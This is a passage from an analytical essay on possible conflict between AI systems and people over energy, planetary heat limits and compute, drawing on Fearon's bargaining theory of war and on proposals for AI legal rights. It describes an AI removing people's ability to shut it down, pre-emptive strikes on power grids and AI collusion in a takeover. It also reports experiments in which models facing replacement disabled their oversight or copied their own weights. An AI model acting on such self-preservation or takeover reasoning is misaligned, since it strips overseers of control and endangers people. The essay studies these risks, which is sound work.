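| The Sun's whole output | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |
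| The output of 100 billion stars like the Sun | 4.5 parts in 10²¹ |

A patient AI that was sure of reaching the stars would plan around the last row from the beginning. An AI that doubted it would ever leave, or that needed factories quickly to beat a rival, would be closer to the first row.

Reaching the second row would also take time. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes machines taking Mercury apart over about three decades to build a Dyson swarm. An AI would first have to build rockets and mining machines, most likely on Earth. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is both more plausible and much more important than a Dyson sphere.

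An AI powered by clean fusion reactors would still warm the planet, even without emitting greenhouse gases. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If machines release more heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates heat as fast as it gains it.

Humanity uses an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much. The heat released by human energy use is so small by comparison that it is negligible for now, at about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of extra warming from greenhouse gases.

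Suppose total energy use grew by 30% a year, close to the rate at which people expanded solar capacity between 2014 and 2024. It would be a hundred times as high after about 17.6 years (ln 100 / ln 1.3). Machines would then release nearly 4 watts of heat per square metre, more than today's greenhouse effect from human activity.

The energy a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature (measured from absolute zero), so a small rise in temperature gets rid of a lot of heat. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming is

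Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*S*)^¼ − 1]

where *T* is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), *Q* is the heat from machines, and *S* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. With *Q*/*S* at about 0.0165, the warming comes to 1.2°C.

Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming from machines' heat, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C, so it may be a little low. It also leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about four watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. The oceans warm slowly, though, so most people would not feel the full effect within 18 years.

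If growth continued, the situation would quickly get much worse. The effects in this table come from research that Balbi and Lingam review, and the times follow from their formula.

| Warming before feedbacks | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | About as much warming as people had caused by 2022 | 100 times | 233 | 18 |
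| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 520 times | 316 | 24 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people and many other mammals | 1,070 times | 352 | 27 |
| 42°C | The Earth starts to lose its oceans | 4,380 times | 423 | 32 |

At 30% growth, only six years separate the first two rows. The result also doesn't depend much on the starting level. If an AI's energy use alone grew at 30%, starting from 1% of today's human total, it would take about 35 years to reach the level in the first row.

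Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's limited capacity for heat will become the main limit on AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. Reaching that limit would take longer at the present growth rate of AI's electricity use. Nachtrieb and Smith, who seem to count all data centres as AI, estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its use has recently grown by 15% a year. At that rate, AI would need about 70 years to reach a hundred times today's total human energy use. They also expect high energy prices and more efficient chips to slow the growth, so 30% a year is better read as what a very capable AI might manage with its own factories than as a forecast.

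AI and people would reach other limits before they ran out of fuel. Seawater contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this deuterium holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last about 250 million years at a hundred times today's energy use.

Balbi and Lingam find that perfect solar panels on the ground would add at best 30% as much heat as nuclear reactors producing the same power, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would need about five times the area, which could cancel the advantage. Masley's estimate for American solar farms implies 11 watts per square metre. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in energy use would also take 180 million square kilometres,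 more than all the dry land on Earth.

An AI could avoid most of the warming by putting its computers in space, where they would not heat the Earth. To keep the extra warming below about 0.1°C, it would have to limit energy use on the ground to roughly eight times today's human total. At 30% annual growth, it would reach that level in about eight years. By then it would need working factories in space, or it would have to slow its growth until it had them.

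In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt that many people might die as a side effect of industrial growth. Levin thinks people would notice the land filling up and the temperature rising, and would probably fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once. He expects either fairly few deaths or extinction.

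## How could conflict between AI and people begin over these resources?

People who saw an AI covering farmland or heating the planet might well try to stop it, as Levin expects, and an AI that foresaw this might act against them first. So a conflict over resources can start for reasons that have little to do with what people own.

### Side effects, rivalry and pre-emption

An AI could harm people without attacking them or even knowing they exist, for example by draining an aquifer that farmers rely on.

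In a rivalry, both sides know they want the same thing. During a heatwave, for example, a city might need power for air conditioning from the same substation that supplies an AI's servers. The two sides might settle the conflict through prices, in court or by force.

Conflict could begin through pre-emption, where one side attacks to stop the other from doing something later. People can cut off an AI's power, delete it, or build a competing AI that would use the same chips and energy for something else. Any of these could keep the AI from reaching its goal, so it would have some reason to take away people's ability to do them.

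An AI could have a reason to act against people even if they own nothing worth taking. For example, a village might have poor soil, almost permanent cloud and no minerals, but its people might be able to reach a switch that cuts the AI's power. The AI would then have a reason to keep the villagers away from the switch, or to get rid of them.

Countries also attack things they don't want for themselves. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and it had no plans to use the reactor.

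People might act first. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company can change or delete it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that the company could have good reason to do so even if the AI had done no harm. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and it takes up chips that the replacement could use. If the AI resisted, the police and the government would probably side with the company, so the AI might come to see all of them as threats. Threatening to punish it for resisting would do little to deter it, because it would already expect people to switch it off.

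Salib and Goldstein also describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that other systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight or copied what appeared to be their own model files to another server. The researchers had set up these situations to see whether models would resist, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would resist in ordinary use.

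An AI has more to lose from a power cut than a person has from a frozen bank account. A person whose account is frozen can still think and argue with the bank, but an AI can do nothing once its servers stop. Cutting off its energy therefore disables it as well as taking a resource from it.

### Why a deal should be possible

Even when each side could gain by attacking, both would usually do better by agreeing to share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared.

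Suppose people and an AI both want an energy supply worth 100. People have a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. People can expect to get 60 from a war (70 − 10) and the AI can expect 20 (30 − 10). The war would waste the other 20, so both sides would prefer any split that gave people between 60 and 80.

Fearon finds three reasons rational countries might fail to make a deal. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. They may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Or they may want something they can't divide, although he finds this explanation less convincing, since whoever gets the thing can usually give up something else in return.

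Energy and matter are very easy to divide, which should help AI and people reach deals over them. They can share a power station's output in any proportion and split a heap of ore by weight. A switch that turns off the AI is harder to share, because it either works or it doesn't.

Secrets are a more serious problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Japanese leaders couldn't change this by announcing that their army was good, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would be in the same position, because people would fix the flaw as soon as they heard about it.

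If people put their own chance of winning a fight at 80% and the AI put its own at 50%, people would want at least 70 and the AI at least 40. Those demands add up to 110, but there would be only 100 to divide, so they might fight even though both would regret it.

### When one side is getting stronger

Deals can also fail when both sides agree about the odds and can divide everything. The danger is greater with matter, energy and compute, because whoever gets them can use them to become more powerful. Money can buy weapons too, so the difference is one of degree, but an AI that receives chips and the electricity to run them can use them immediately.

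Suppose the resources in dispute yield 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets everything in both. Each side still loses 10 if they fight. People have a 70% chance of winning in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second, because the AI will have built so much by then.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they wait, the AI will have to offer them only what they could expect from fighting in the second period, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Even if the AI gives them everything in the first period, they will get only 100 + 10 = 110, so they do better by fighting now.

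| | People's total | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| People fight now | 130 | 50 |
| People get everything now and 10 later | 110 | 90 |
| People get 70 in each period | 140 | 60 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to a war. But people have no reason to believe the AI's promise of 70 in the second period, because by then it could give them 10 and they would have to accept it. This problem can arise without hatred or misunderstanding. Fearon explains that in such cases the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

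A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If people's chance fell only to 40%, the AI would have to give them 30 in the second period, and 100 + 30 would match what they could get by fighting. The AI might therefore keep the peace by limiting its own growth, for example by leaving some planned data centres unbuilt. Fearon notes that a rising country can have the same reason to give up some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes let their rivals gain territory to offset their own gains. People could check much of such a deal, because data centres and power stations are large and hard to hide. Better software, which can make the same chips far more useful, would be harder to detect.

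In Fearon's own model the periods go on for ever, and the weakening side attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ is the rising side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ is its chance from the next period on. The weakening side's losses from fighting are *c*, measured in years of the resources' total yield, and δ is again the discount factor.

Suppose people would lose one year's yield by fighting a war, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning it now. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, people would attack if they expected the AI's chance to rise above about 34% next year and stay there. With a δ of 0.5, they would not attack however much they expected its chance to rise. Patience can therefore give people a reason to attack a growing AI early, though it can also give an AI a reason to tax people rather than rob them.

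Either side might also have better odds if it struck first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the dispute is again over 100 and war costs each side 10. If the AI would win 60% of the time by striking first, it would need at least 50 to accept peace. If people would win 65% of the time by striking first, they would need at least 55, so no split would satisfy both. A long future of repeated deals wouldn't help, since a successful first strike could remove the other side for good.

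Fearon doubts that countries often face such a large advantage, and he finds no sign that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914. Such an advantage may be more likely with AI, because an AI might be able to disable many power stations at once through their software, and people might be able to shut down many data centres just as quickly.

### Giving ground a little at a time

A rising side can sometimes gain everything without a war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies two countries that bargain over territory year after year. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory a country holds this year affects its chance of winning a war next year.

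In this model, war never breaks out if small transfers change the odds only slightly. Instead, one side often gives up territory in a series of concessions, each too small to be worth fighting over.

Suppose each country's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the accepting country would lose the equivalent of one year's yield of all the territory by fighting a war, and δ is 0.9. The proposing country then gains 1% of the total territory each year. If they start with half each, the accepting country has nothing left after about 50 years.

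Fearon compares this with bargaining over something that doesn't affect military strength. With the same numbers, the proposing country would gain 10% once and then stop. So if people and an AI were dividing a collection of paintings, people might lose a tenth of it and keep the rest. If they were dividing power stations, people might lose much less in the first year but eventually all of them.

This example depends on only one side making proposals. More generally, Fearon finds that the result depends on how much extra territory improves a country's odds. If a little more territory makes a big difference, and one country starts out clearly larger, the smaller one tends to end up with little or nothing. If it makes only a small difference, the two usually move towards a roughly equal split that lasts.

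Fearon's main cases assume that both sides are equally good at turning resources into military strength. On that assumption, if territory made a big difference, the AI would disappear, because people control nearly all the world's energy today. But an AI that could get much more military strength from each power station would not need to start with as many.

In Fearon's model, war becomes possible again when the sides can't make transfers small enough, or when a small transfer causes a jump in the odds of winning. His example is a river between two capitals. A country that holds its own bank is easy to defend, but one that loses it may soon lose its capital, so a country might fight over a narrow strip of land. His earlier paper gives a real case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad.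 The Finns were afraid that he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

Giving an AI another thousandth of the electricity supply would only slightly weaken people's bargaining position. Giving it the last chip factory that still needs human workers, or giving up the ability to switch it off, would weaken that position much more. People could make the off switch easier to bargain over by having many switches, each controlling a small share of the AI's chips. This might prevent a war, but it would also let people give away their control a little at a time.

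### Is this harder for people and AI than for two countries?

Goldstein uses Fearon's ideas to argue that war would be especially likely between people and AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger AI would have no need to bargain with people.

He expects the two sides to have trouble agreeing on who would win, because nobody has fought such a war. An AI's test score can't be converted into a probability of winning a war, and researchers still understand little about how AI models reach their decisions. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI can never be more than an obedient tool would put people's chance of winning at nearly 100% and see no need to bargain.

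Goldstein also expects AI to improve quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which Fearon's later paper suggests would be more dangerous than gradual change. Some of the most likely disputes would be about power, such as whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger, which makes it harder for them to enforce any agreement on the next step.

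A war could also be harder to limit once it had started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries can limit a war without formal talks by keeping to obvious limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. This works best when both sides have similar things to protect, so that each spares the other's cities to keep its own safe. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or cities for people to spare. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so people couldn't bomb them without killing other people.

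Goldstein mentions a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that countries publish price lists for the damage they might do to each other. With AIs, people could match each of their cities with a particular cluster of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any fighting would be more likely to stay at its borders.

He thinks AIs might not care much about physical territory. This seems doubtful for an AI that wants compute, because compute requires buildings, power lines and cooling in particular places. An AI with sites to protect would also have more reason to agree to limits on a war.

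### Data centres as targets

Data centres are expensive, and they are easy to break because they can't run without their electrical equipment. If fighting would destroy 80% of the compute in dispute, two evenly matched sides could each expect to get only a tenth of it. Both would then prefer any agreed split that gave each more than a tenth, which makes force less attractive to anyone who wants to use the equipment afterwards.

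The fragility of chips does much less to deter someone who only wants to stop the other side than someone who wants to capture the chips. People who wanted to shut down an AI could cut its power lines and accept the loss of the chips. An AI that feared a rival could destroy a half-built data centre it could not capture. An AI might also take over a working data centre through its software without damaging anything, so the chips' fragility would not deter it.

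People also can't be sure that destroying one site would stop an AI. An AI that had copied its model files to other sites would survive, though with less compute. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 analysis in which Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND argued that people might have to shut down the whole internet to stop a rogue AI. Shutting it down would also do people great harm, so they might put it off until it was too late.

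For now, an AI's dependence on human suppliers probably deters it from going to war with people more than the fragility of its chips does, because if it won a war tomorrow, nobody would be left to make new chips. But if people could see that this dependence was about to end, they would have a reason to attack while it lasted.

### Could legal rights make a deal hold?

Salib and Goldstein propose a way for people and an AI to trust a deal with each other. They begin with a simple game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers in the game represent how well each side does, and only their order matters.

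| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AI and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and each get a payoff of 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

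A law that banned companies from deleting AIs might not help much. Salib and Goldstein point out that such a law takes from people roughly what it gives the AI, so the AI might expect people to repeal it later. The law can also fail if the total to be divided is too small. If people exploit an AI that obeys them, the law has to leave the AI with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people with more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. This is possible with a total of 5,000, for instance with 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people, but not with a total of 3,999.

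One proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The contracts would be ordinary deals, such as compute in exchange for a cure for a cancer, rather than promises never to destroy each other, which nobody would be left to enforce after one side broke them. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of all later deals.

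With the numbers in the table, keeping the peace would be worth more than a surprise attack if trade added more than 2,000 to what each side got from peace. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking too, since it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could make people's peaceful intentions clear enough for both sides to choose peace. Fearon's 1995 paper gives this some support, since he thinks two countries in this position could easily settle on peace by talking.

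They would not let AIs improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities secret, because any of these could upset the balance of power. But buying compute could do much the same. An AI that took payment in chips could think for longer or do more work at once, so even a fair deal could bring the two sides closer to the situation in Fearon's examples.

Salib and Goldstein would respect an AI's rights only as long as it didn't use its wealth to become more able to harm people. This condition would help if people could tell what the AI was using its chips for. They also accept that these rights would do little good once people could offer nothing an AI wanted, since it would then lose nothing by ending trade.

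### Would rich AIs have a reason to revolt?

Matthew Barnett thinks that human wages may eventually collapse, but he is more hopeful about avoiding war. He argues that very capable AIs could become far richer than people just by selling their work. These AIs would then have little to gain from a violent takeover, just as Jeff Bezos has no good reason to rob someone who earns the minimum wage. A takeover would also be costly and risky.

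Barnett adds that AIs would want the law to protect their own property, including from one another, and that robbing people would weaken that protection. If a country seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would worry that they might be next. AIs might worry about something similar, because newer models will eventually make each of them obsolete.

Critics reply that AIs might obey the law only until they were strong enough to break it safely, building up wealth and trust in the meantime. If AIs could take over by working together, they could also share everything among themselves and leave people with nothing. Barnett doubts that AIs with different goals would unite against people. But his comparison with the elderly is weaker than it looks, because most young people expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human. AIs could agree on a rule that protected obsolete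 AIs but not people.

AIs might not get rich by selling their work. People could train more AIs to compete with them, which would push down the price of AI work much as Barnett expects AI to push down human wages. Salib and Goldstein also note that, under present law, an AI's owner keeps whatever it earns, so Barnett's argument seems to depend on AIs having something like the property rights they propose.

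Unlike Bezos, an AI might also have to worry that people will switch it off. Barnett answers that people would be too weak to threaten much more capable AIs. This may be right in the long run, but people would still be a threat while the AIs were catching up, and by Fearon's reasoning they would have the most reason to attack then.

Barnett worries about a large war between AIs, fought with robot armies and weapons more destructive than today's. Such a war could kill people even if neither side wanted anything people had.
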